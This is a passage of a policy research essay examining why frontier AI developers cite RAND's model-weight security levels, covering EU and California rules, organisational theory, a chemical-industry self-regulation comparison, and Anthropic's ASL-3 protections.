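Like RAND's scale, the Code has a goal and a list of measures. But RAND set the goal for each level, while the Code lets each company write its own.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, leaves even more to the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes its requirement that large developers "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, but the law doesn't specify how capable an attacker those protections should stop. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a framework. Neither state made RAND's levels a requirement.

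California's law also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". METR quotes this clause in its template policy. The clause may partly explain why OpenAI's compliance document cites ISO 27001, an international standard. RAND's report is not a formal national or international standard. It could count as a consensus best practice, but only if enough of the industry accepted it.

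### SL3 in the draft Code

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, would have made RAND's third security level the minimum for signatories, committing them to "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The final text, published in July, removed that minimum.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
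| Attackers to stop | Well-resourced, motivated attackers below the level of a state, including human or AI insiders | Attackers the company specifies, including insiders and non-state outsiders |
| Minimum level | SL3 or equivalent | None by number |
| Higher levels | SL4 and SL5, as examples of stronger goals | None by number |
| Role of RAND's report | Defines the minimum | An example of guidance against which a company compares its measures |

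The Code still cites RAND. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must prepare a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The report must explain how the company's measures meet its security goal and how far they align with relevant standards or guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". A company can meet this requirement without claiming any RAND level.

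METR changed its template policies as the Code changed. In the version based on the third draft, METR made SL3 the general minimum and called for SL4 or higher before a developer built a model that could substantially automate AI research, although nobody had yet developed the measures needed for that level of security. After the final Code came out, METR removed SL3 from the template's summary and kept it only for some dangerous capabilities.

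In their statement accompanying the final text, the chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they did not say whether either related to SL3. Companies had reason to welcome the change. The reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so a rule requiring that level from August 2025 might have left both in breach. Google was then recommending only SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, though it said its own security might be higher. None of this proves that companies lobbied against the SL3 minimum.

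### Did the rules come first?

The earliest cases don't fit the explanation that developers adopted RAND's terms to satisfy regulators. If that were the reason, they should have adopted the terms after the rules took shape, or at least once they could see what the rules would contain. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, based its ASL-3 security measures on RAND's forthcoming report, and Google DeepMind gave RAND equivalents for its own scale in May 2024. The AI Act came into force that August, and California passed its law more than a year later.

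Google's full switch to RAND's levels in February 2025 is harder to judge. It came after the second draft of the Code, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates to December 19, 2024, and before the third draft, of March 11, 2025. The drafters held workshops with AI companies, so Google's staff may have known that RAND's levels were under discussion.

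RAND and the developers seem more likely to have influenced the Code's drafters than the other way round. Google recommended SL2 for dangerous misuse a month before the draft Code required SL3. A company writing for the drafters would hardly have chosen a level that made its policy look weaker than the coming rule. Google also kept RAND's levels after the Code dropped its SL3 minimum.

Microsoft fits the legibility explanation better. It began calling RAND's levels a benchmark in its 2026 framework, after the EU had finished the Code, which mentions RAND's report by name. But an official would learn little from the framework about how Microsoft's security compares with RAND's guidance, because Microsoft doesn't state a level.

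### Where companies put the levels

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for complying with the law. If RAND's levels were mainly for regulators, they should appear in the compliance documents.

OpenAI doesn't use them in its compliance document. Instead, most of its list of security measures follows the Code's appendix, with nearly the same headings in the same order.

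| Heading | Measures in the Code's appendix | Measures in OpenAI's document |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of unreleased weights | Register of all copies, encryption of at least 256-bit strength, limits on physical access | Encryption, approval by several people, logging, limits on physical access |
| Hardening access through software interfaces | Access reviews at least every six months, limits on the rate of output | "Regular review" of access, rate limits |
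| Insider threats | Background checks, training, isolation of models, checks for tampering in training data | Screening, training, isolation of models |
| Security assurance | Independent reviews, simulated attacks, integrity tests of staff | Outside assessments, simulated attacks, SOC 2 audits, ISO 27001 certification |

OpenAI made its security easier for European officials to read by using the regulator's own categories rather than RAND's scale. A company that wants to pass an inspection has good reason to organize its answers the way the regulator organizes its requirements. OpenAI was less specific than the Code in places. It replaced the six-month interval with "regular" and left out the strength of the encryption.

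OpenAI's document doesn't specify which attackers its defences should stop, though the Code requires such a goal. This isn't necessarily a breach, because OpenAI describes the document as a public summary and the Code requires the goal in the report for the AI Office. Companies must submit that report without redactions unless national security law requires them. OpenAI may well have compared itself with RAND's levels in that report. If so, public documents understate how much companies use RAND's terms with regulators.

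Anthropic's case is less clear. When it introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, Anthropic said the framework covers the protection of model weights and would be the one it uses for California's law and other rules. The announcement doesn't mention RAND, but the framework itself may. The SL4 recommendation appears in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company says reflects its view of best practice, even where that differs from the law.

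Including SL4 in a voluntary policy makes more sense if Anthropic hoped a future law would require SL4 of everyone than if it wanted to show that it complies with current law. That hope would fit Anthropic's account of how its earlier policies influenced legislation, and Karnofsky's wish to be able to ask governments to enforce the industry recommendations. Anthropic may therefore want regulators to understand its security claims more so that it can propose rules than so that it can show compliance.

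*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes with approval that Google hasn't published a separate compliance document. Regulators who read Google's framework will therefore find RAND's levels, mostly as recommendations for the whole field.

### The risk of being precise

If regulators can easily check a company's security claim, they can also easily use it against the company. California's law makes this risk unusually direct. The state didn't write detailed security rules, but it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a promise they add to a framework becomes a legal obligation.

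The wording of the promise then matters a great deal. The examples below are invented, apart from the last, which paraphrases Anthropic's recommendation.

| What a company might write | What an official would need to show to prove it had broken its word |
|---|---|
| Two people approve every copy of the weights | One copy that only one person approved |
| We hold an ISO 27001 certificate | That the certificate has lapsed |
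| Our security meets RAND's SL3 goal | That a crime syndicate or an insider could probably steal the weights |
| All developers should have security roughly in line with SL4 | Nothing, since this is not a promise about the company |

A company that makes a long list of promises will probably break one eventually. If it lists 50 measures and has an independent 2% chance of lapsing on each in a given year, the chance of at least one lapse that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A careful lawyer would advise the company to promise a goal instead, and Google's decision to adopt RAND's goals without the benchmarks is consistent with that advice.

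California's fines are too small to explain much of this caution. The law caps them at $1 million per violation. In the example, the company would expect one lapse a year, so it would pay about $1 million a year on average even if the state caught every lapse and imposed the maximum fine. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing probably worries more about lawsuits and bad publicity.

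The timing also suggests that legal exposure was not the original reason for the vagueness. In 2023 Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once RAND's report was out. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic did not follow with the list. By February 2025 both Anthropic and Google had moved away from listing measures, and California law did not yet require either company to follow its own framework. Wanting flexibility, or wanting to keep details from attackers, better explains those decisions. But the law now gives both companies a reason not to bring the lists back.

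Keeping RAND's levels in a voluntary policy gives a developer limited legal protection. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2020 it settled with Zoom after alleging that the company had falsely advertised end-to-end encryption for its video calls, a technical claim precise enough for the agency to disprove.

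The commission can also compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Internal records might then show that a company's staff knew its security fell short of its published claims. That risk gives developers another reason to keep their claims few and general.

Anthropic has supported part of this legal exposure. Its proposal for a federal law would make it illegal for developers to lie about complying with their own frameworks. It also called for flexible, lightweight standards that don't lock in particular technical methods. There are good reasons for both positions, but a law that combined them would punish false statements while letting companies decide how much to disclose.

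Vague terms slow enforcement even when a law is in place. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a 2022 US law requires critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents, yet four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. "SL3" is better defined, but a regulator would still have to decide whether it means meeting RAND's goal or implementing RAND's full list of measures.

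### Spending on what regulators can check

A developer that wants to satisfy regulators should spend money on security that regulators can verify. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

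These powers make some kinds of security easier to check than others. An official can ask for the register of devices that store the weights, the dates of the last access reviews and a copy of an outside security report. Finding out whether a foreign intelligence agency could get past the company's defenses takes a team of skilled attackers with access to the company's internal network, not just to the model.

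Suppose keeping the register and reviewing access costs $3 million a year, and a regulator who found them missing would impose a $100 million fine. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected fine is $50 million, so the company will keep the register and review access. Now suppose protection against a routine state operation costs $300 million, and the regulator has only a 1% chance of noticing that it is inadequate. The expected fine is $1 million, so the company will not buy that protection just to avoid the fine. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

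Making security claims readable to regulators should therefore lead developers to spend real money on the lower levels of RAND's scale and on the parts of SL3 that leave records, such as access limits, staff screening and outside tests. It gives them much less reason to pay for SL4. It also favours certificates and paperwork, some of which a secure company would not need.

How much this spending achieves depends on the regulator's staff. When the chairs finished the Code, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and for faster hiring and higher pay to attract technical experts. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about a proposed American framework that would require a federal agency to evaluate models before release. The agency could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed the evaluation deadline, so the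 requirement's effect would depend on the agency's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

Mitch and colleagues describe a regime that could check more, in which inspectors would visit developers in person and government teams would try to break into their systems. A company that claimed SL4 would have to expect those teams to test the claim. Of the four options they compare, Mitch and colleagues expect this one to achieve the highest security, including protection against states, and to cost the industry the most.

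## Imitation, shared professionals and outside pressure

A company might cite RAND to save effort, to coordinate with rivals, to look trustworthy or to satisfy regulators. Companies can also become alike without any such plan. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that once a group of organisations becomes a recognisable field, sensible managers who try to change their own organisations end up making them all more similar. They called this institutional isomorphism and traced it to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from people with power over the organisation, mimetic pressure is the pull to copy others, and normative pressure comes from professions whose members share training and values.

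Isomorphism differs from coordination and borrowed credibility in intent. A company that cites SL4 to coordinate wants its rivals to notice, and one that cites RAND to look trustworthy wants the public or officials to notice. Under isomorphism, a security manager writes "SL4" because that is what people in the job call it. Internal planning documents would help distinguish these explanations, because companies don't write them for outsiders to read. Without them, the evidence has to come from dates, wording and the careers of the people involved.

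### When organisations grow alike

Powell (2023) summarised the theory in a lecture that reused the essay's title, *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Organisations become similar where competition is fierce and performance decides who survives. Where competition is weaker, they may still become similar if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of the conditions below holds.

| Pressure | Condition | What to look for in developers' policies |
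|---|---|---|
| Coercive | The organisations answer to the same formal or informal regulation | Companies adopt the terms after someone with power over them asks |
| Mimetic | Success is ambiguous or hard to predict | Later policies resemble those of prominent earlier ones |
| Normative | A profession is active inside the organisations, or they need certification | Companies whose staff move in the same professional circle use the same terms |

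The theory should apply to frontier developers. They compete fiercely, but hardly at all on how well they protect their weights. Customers can't see those defences, so a company with poor ones may keep winning business for years. The field is also fairly well structured, with a shared industry body, common commitments from the Seoul summit and comparisons of developers' policies by METR.

The theory is hard to test, though. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, reviewed decades of research and found it hard to say how much support the basic claim had, because researchers disagreed about what should become similar and how to measure it. They describe a study which found that British public organisations largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice. Similarly, all twelve AI developers in METR's comparison publish a safety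 framework, as people in the field now expect, but only two use RAND's level numbers.

### Pressure from governments and customers

No law requires RAND's levels, and the one draft rule that would have required them came after Google had switched. But customers can also exert coercive pressure. Boxenbaum and Jonsson give the example of buyers who insist that a supplier hold an ISO certificate.

AI companies face that kind of demand, and it pushes them towards a different vocabulary. Business customers commonly ask for SOC 2 reports or ISO 27001 certificates, and OpenAI cites both. Coercive pressure therefore explains a company that kept away from RAND's levels better than it explains the two that use them. Reviewing the essay forty years on, Powell doubted how new this part of the theory was, remarking that coercive isomorphism sounds like "resource dependence", an older idea that organisations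 do what the people who supply their money want. OpenAI's certificates also fit that older idea.

Public distrust is a less specific kind of pressure. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that the codes emerged in industries that citizens and government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. Many people think that about AI. Their distrust may help explain why developers publish safety frameworks at all, but it gives developers no particular reason to prefer RAND's terms.

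### Copying other developers

Developers are probably inclined to copy one another's security practices, because they can rarely tell whose defences work. The study *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* distinguishes three ways organisations copy: they adopt common practices, follow organisations with certain traits, or adopt practices that appear to have worked. It found that uncertainty strengthened the first kind of copying and, in some cases, the second, but did not strengthen the copying of practices that appeared to have worked.

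RAND's levels were never common, so a company that copied the majority would not have adopted them. A company that copied a prominent developer could have followed Google's use of them from February 2025. Of the other eleven developers, only Anthropic seems to have done so, a year later, and it already knew about RAND's work because its first policy, in 2023, had drawn on an unfinished version. The smaller developers did not follow Google, although they had the most reason to copy a leader.

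Imitation is clearer in other parts of the frameworks. Microsoft's wording on secure workstations is nearly the same as Google's, although both may have taken it from a common source. Numbered levels also spread. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set out how laboratories should handle dangerous organisms. Google DeepMind's security scale, numbered 0 to 4, followed eight months later, and G42 has four levels. These companies may have copied one another, or each may have found numbers useful. Either way, this similarity in the form of the policies doesn't explain why a company would choose RAND's levels over a set of its own.

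Boxenbaum and Jonsson also describe a study of where an elite financial firm got its new ideas. The firm tended to copy highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. People carry practices with them when they change jobs, which makes imitation hard to separate from the influence of a shared profession.

### The people behind the RAND report

The case for normative pressure is much better, because staff at the developers helped RAND write the report. RAND gives the make-up of its 32 interviewees:

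| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations | 4 |
| Government national security staff specialising in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 |
| Insider threat experts | 2 |

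Eighteen of the 32, or 56%, worked or had worked at the kind of organisation the report was about. Besides asking its experts questions, RAND had them challenge its draft scores for the attacks. When their advice on the levels conflicted, it looked for reasonable compromises.

RAND thanks 18 experts by name, without giving their employers. Three of them were chief information security officers at the time: Jason Clinton at Anthropic, Vijay Bolina at Google DeepMind and Phil Venables at Google Cloud. Anthropic and Google are also the two developers that now cite the levels by number. The overlap suggests a link, but other experts chose to remain anonymous, and OpenAI's security staff may have been among them. RAND also thanks Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, which doesn't use RAND's terms.

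Two more people connect RAND with Anthropic's governance. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, co-wrote the 2023 interim report, which introduced much of this work, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trustees gain the power over time to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. Matheny left in December 2023 to preempt potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Paul Christiano, one of the experts RAND thanks, was a trustee until April 2024, when he left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety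 Institute.

Both men had therefore left the Trust before RAND published its final report in May 2024. The Trust chooses directors and does not write security policy, and there is no evidence that either man used his seat to promote RAND's scale. Their overlapping roles matter because people at RAND and Anthropic knew each other and worked on the same problems, so they could learn each other's vocabulary without the published report.

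Holden Karnofsky is a more direct link. RAND's report thanks him for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking, and he later led the rewrite in which Anthropic adopted the term "RAND SL4". He would have known what RAND's fourth level meant and had little reason to invent another name for it. He had also contributed to METR's early work on safety frameworks and spent years at Open Philanthropy, which funded RAND.

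### Was the vocabulary ever external?

RAND's security levels are only partly an outside standard, because a developer that refers to them is to some extent citing the considered opinion of its own employees and people they know in government. Anthropic's first safety framework drew on RAND's forthcoming report, and RAND's final report then cited that framework as an example of why companies and policymakers needed a shared understanding of security.

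People who had defended AI companies helped shape RAND's scale, which weakens the idea that developers borrowed credibility from an independent authority. Their involvement probably made it a better security standard, though. RAND also kept control of the text, published the experts' disagreements and warned that not everyone it consulted supported every recommendation.

RAND recommended more than the companies were already doing. It listed eight urgent priorities, including cutting the number of people who could reach the weights and setting up insider threat programmes. RAND wrote that frontier companies had not yet put these in place comprehensively but could manage most of them within about a year. A company's security chief might welcome such a list because an outside report can help persuade the people who control the budget, or might equally prefer a standard that would not embarrass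 the company. The interviews were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more.

Powell has since suggested two mechanisms that are not in the 1983 essay: proselytising, in which someone publicly promotes a practice, and convening, in which someone brings people together and sets the agenda. RAND's workshops are a fair example of convening. METR's template policies, which include references to SL3, are close to proselytising.

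### Why the convergence stopped

Only two of twelve organisations use the same numbers, which a theory of why organisations grow alike needs to explain. Beckert's *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) argues that the tradition's thirty years of attention to convergence had produced a one-sided picture that overlooks how institutions grow apart.

Powell asks what happens if different groups of professionals clash. AI companies employ two such groups. Corporate security specialists think in terms of certificates, audits and lists of controls. People who came to AI from national security or safety research tend to start with the attacker and ask who might steal the model. Amazon writes like the first group, and Anthropic mostly writes like the second. Google has plenty of people from both groups.

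Earlier studies reviewed by Boxenbaum and Jonsson offer some support for this reading. Mutual fund companies with a strong group of financial analysts were slower to adopt products that went against the analysts' norms, such as index funds. Radio stations copied competitive strategies within their local markets, which produced clusters of similar stations rather than a uniform industry. A profession can spread a practice among its members and hold it back elsewhere. If that happened here, Google and Anthropic form one such cluster, and RAND's vocabulary will spread further mainly when developers hire people who already use it.

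### Saying one thing and doing another

Organisations that adopt a practice because others expect it may do little to carry it out. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called this decoupling. An organisation needs to look proper to survive, but the practices that make it look proper often interfere with its work, so it keeps them as formal policy without following them day to day.

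They described how organisations manage this without much outright lying. Managers make goals vague or replace them with activities, so hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and schools produce students rather than learning. Managers also avoid collecting data on results, leave the work to professionals whom nobody supervises closely, and keep inspections rare and ceremonial. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, and outsiders cooperate because accepting a credential at face value is easier than checking it.

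Parts of this fit the developers well, since goals without benchmarks are hard for outsiders to test. But decoupling requires a promise, and the developers have promised very little about RAND's levels. The gap is mostly between using the scale and committing to it, and readers can see it in the published text.

Meyer and Rowan wrote that an organisation that doesn't want to decouple can admit that its structure doesn't suit its work, or it can promise reform. They thought both options would harm the organisation. Promising reform, for example, makes the current structure look improper, because it places the proper one in the future. Anthropic has been open about the gaps in its current safeguards. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, that kind of candour reduces confidence in a company, so Anthropic deserves some credit for it.

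Meyer and Rowan also warned against equating decoupling with fraud or failure. Staff who have to keep up a public front often work hard behind it to make things run properly, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether such organisations do better or worse overall. An AI developer could describe its security level vaguely and still have excellent security.

Later studies have looked at when decoupling happens. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, organisations are more likely to decouple when someone forces a practice on them, when they distrust whoever is applying the pressure and when they doubt that the practice works. They are less likely to do so when powerful people inside the organisation care about the outcome or when someone they depend on is watching. Employees can also refuse to take part if decoupling takes them too far from their professional role.

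On this evidence, the risk is lower at SL3 than at SL4 and SL5, where RAND's experts disagreed about whether the measures would stop anyone. The security staff who helped RAND provide some protection, because a chief security officer who spent hours arguing over the scores is less likely to use the result just for show.

### Early and late adopters

The date of adoption may be evidence of the motive. In 1983 Tolbert and Zucker published a study of American cities that introduced civil service procedures, such as hiring by examination, between 1880 and 1935. A city's characteristics predicted early adoption, which suggests that early reformers had particular problems to solve. Those characteristics did not predict late adoption, by which time a proper city was expected to have the procedures.

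Research on executive pay points the same way. In a study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarise, companies that were late to adopt long-term incentive plans for their chief executives were less likely than early adopters to put the plans into practice. But Boxenbaum and Jonsson also describe work by Kennedy and Fiss (2009), who found that early and late adopters alike hoped for both better performance and greater acceptance, which challenges a neat division between the two groups.

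Google appears to have adopted RAND's vocabulary early because it needed to connect its capability thresholds to security levels. Anthropic is harder to classify because it drew on RAND's ideas early but adopted RAND's level numbers late, so the date a company starts using a label doesn't reliably show when it started using the idea.

The twelve developers allow a rough version of Tolbert and Zucker's test. A company needs a scale of protection mainly if it has capability thresholds to attach it to. Four of the nine developers with thresholds cite RAND in some form, and none of the three without them does, as one would expect if need still drives adoption. But the numbers are tiny. If four citations had fallen on the twelve companies at random, all four would have landed among the nine about a quarter of the time. Better evidence would come later, if companies with no thresholds began to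 cite SL3 because everyone else did.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried to raise standards without a regulator, and researchers have measured the results. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that its main trade association made a condition of membership.

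The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association, whose approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", did not expel any company for falling short.

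King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used official data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The number of participating companies rose from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996.

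Participants were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. In King and Lenox's main comparison, they also cleaned up more slowly than companies outside the programme. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few firms joined or left in those years. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme helped, but they hesitated to conclude that it did harm.

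The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies that had not joined.

The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were, and the statistical models explained only a small part of the differences in how much companies improved. The codes also covered more than emissions. But the finding is discouraging for those who hope that shared norms and peer pressure are enough, because Responsible Care had a good deal of both. The association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where leading firms could identify laggards and pressure them.

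### Inspectors and certificates

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, appears to have reduced the risk of accidents. Few companies were involved, and regulation limited competition between them. The institute could also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At least twice it gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

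Responsible Care later moved in that direction. By October 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King found that successful programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, have someone impartial check compliance, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

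The evidence on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's study of about 3,700 American facilities, found that joining improved facilities' compliance with government regulations. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reported that members also polluted less on average. They think of such a standard as a club that gives each member a share of its good name, which a company wouldn't get by doing the same work alone.

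A club keeps its good reputation only if it can exclude companies that don't do the required work. A facility must satisfy an outside auditor to get an ISO 14001 certificate, whereas early members of Responsible Care assessed their own compliance. Neither standard sets a pollution limit, and ISO 14001's auditors check how a facility manages its environmental effects, not whether its emissions are low. So auditing procedures can apparently accompany better results, even if nobody certifies the results.

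### A scale that nobody certifies

An auditor could check RAND's benchmarks far more easily than its goals, and the ISO 14001 studies suggest that such an audit might be worthwhile. Google adopted only the goals, leaving out the half of the scale that an auditor could use.

As developers use it now, RAND's scale puts even less pressure on companies to comply than the original Responsible Care did. A company that cites SL4 doesn't have to sign an annual report, join an association that could expel it or attend meetings where its peers compare scores. If the chemical industry's arrangements were too weak to change behaviour, a citation alone is unlikely to do so.

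Two differences favour the AI companies. Much of the harm from a chemical plant's pollution falls on its neighbours, while the theft of a developer's weights harms the developer itself, because they were very expensive to make. The developer therefore has its own reasons to prevent theft, at least until the remaining danger falls mostly on the public. There are also few frontier developers, as there were few companies in nuclear power, which makes inspection practical if a government or an industry body ever wants it.

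Measuring the effect among AI developers would be much harder than it was for King and Lenox, who could study the chemical industry because the law required thousands of plants to report what they released. They warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable public register exists for attempted thefts of model weights, and a successful theft may go undetected.

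The closest equivalent to their comparison of members and non-members is a single pair of companies: Anthropic, which uses RAND's terms, and OpenAI, which has kept its own. The reviews reported in December 2026 rated the two about the same on the scale. Anthropic disputes the ratings, and a recommendation to the whole industry is a weak form of adoption. Still, as far as outsiders can tell, using the vocabulary has not put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

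## Which explanations predict security spending, and what developers have done

Developers could have adopted RAND's terms for any of the five reasons, but the reasons don't all lead to the same security budget. For each reason, the table lists the expected form of adoption, the expected spending, the condition that spending depends on, and the evidence that would count against the explanation.

| Explanation | Form of adoption | Spending | Condition for spending | Evidence against |
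|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower drafting cost | Borrowed phrases, or a level the company already meets | None | Someone reads RAND's measures and finds a gap | The company cites a level it would have to pay to reach |
| Coordination | Rivals name the same high level | Large, mainly at SL4 and above | Confidence that rivals will spend too | Companies cite the level but do nothing to let rivals check |
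| Borrowed credibility | RAND's name where the intended audience will see it | Enough to survive scrutiny | A real chance of exposure, with a penalty | RAND's name only in footnotes, or a scale the company has altered |
| Legibility to regulators | Levels in legal compliance documents | Moderate, on measures that leave records | Inspections and fines | Levels only in voluntary policies |
| Institutional isomorphism | The same terms wherever security staff share a background | Whatever those staff consider normal, with or without the label | Security staff have influence over budgets | Companies with the same professional contacts use different terms |

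Only the coordination explanation predicts heavy spending on defences against states, and only if each developer trusts the others to spend as well. Isomorphism is the hardest to test with budgets, because security staff who think the way RAND does would probably ask for the same money even without a named scale.

### Security that companies would pay for anyway

Every developer has a commercial reason to protect its weights, whether or not it uses RAND's terms. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model doesn't want a competitor to get it for free. So if a developer cites SL3 and then hires more security staff, it might have hired them anyway.

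No developer seems to publish its security budget, so the figures in this example are invented. One developer raises its security budget from $100 million to $180 million in the year after it cites RAND, while a similar developer that doesn't cite RAND goes from $100 million to $170 million. The comparison suggests that citing RAND accounts for about $10 million of the first developer's $80 million increase, assuming the two companies were otherwise alike.

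Security budgets should also be rising for reasons unrelated to RAND. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, lists three reasons Anthropic gives for expecting model theft to become harder to prevent. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps sophisticated attackers. And as Anthropic closes off other ways to obtain a model's abilities, such as training an imitation on its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

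Better evidence that the label had an effect would be an unusual security measure that a company introduced after adopting the label, or an account from someone who saw the decisions being made. There is some evidence of both kinds from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow, because the company has published plans, reports and progress updates. In October 2024, when it replaced the safeguards listed in its policy with broader standards, Anthropic separately posted a non-binding description, under 17 headings, of the security it planned for ASL-3. The planned measures included fake model weights as decoys, research tools that work without direct access to the real weights, and temporary access that requires a hardware key and a colleague's approval. RAND's SL3 benchmark contains similar measures, but Anthropic noted that many of the planned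 measures were already in place.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls. Many followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations. For example, Anthropic required two people to approve access to the weights and allowed only approved software on staff computers.

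Anthropic began to use one less ordinary control, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a large file, the limit makes them slower to steal. As an illustration, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, the copy would take about 93 days, giving the company much longer to notice. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary.

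RAND had recommended bandwidth limits a year earlier. The ASL-3 standard also called for aligning with existing guidance where appropriate, and it listed RAND's report first. The limits are therefore the security work most likely to have resulted from the report. But the company may have influenced RAND instead, since Anthropic's chief information security officer was one of the experts who advised RAND.

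In its longer report on the same protections, Anthropic stated that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5% to 10% range anticipated in the standard. This is one of the few public figures for what any developer invests in security. Without an earlier figure for comparison, readers can't tell whether the standard led Anthropic to hire anyone.

Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet that month. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders and defined them by access rather than skill. The definition includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The only employees ASL-3 still covers are therefore those who can't get access to those systems. RAND's SL3 is meant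 to stop both groups, and its limits on access matter most for the employees Anthropic excluded.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision, and it may have cleared up some confusion. Holden Karnofsky, who was by then working full-time at Anthropic on the policy, recalls that some people thought ASL-3 should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access, while others thought the company was aiming lower. He considers the stricter aim unrealistic in the time available.

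Karnofsky's account is the most direct evidence about whether a security standard changes what a company does. He believes the policy spurred a company-wide effort to reach ASL-3 and led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively, focus more on model weights and put more work into bandwidth limits. He thinks the added capacity was good, but he is less sure about the focus on weights and bandwidth limits. He thinks Anthropic would probably meet the lower version of the standard even without the bandwidth limits, and he worries that a few prominent measures drew effort away from routine security.

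An incident in April 2026 gives some support to that worry, because it suggests that a company could protect its weights very well and still have unauthorized access to its models. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody reached the weights.

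If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's adoption of ASL-3 was substantive. However, ASL-3 was Anthropic's own label, and the company's policy at the time required ASL-3 protections for any model that crossed the relevant threshold. A product team that wanted to release such a model therefore had a reason to help the security team. Anthropic attached no such requirement to SL4 when it began recommending that level to the industry.

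### Anthropic's projects since it cited SL4

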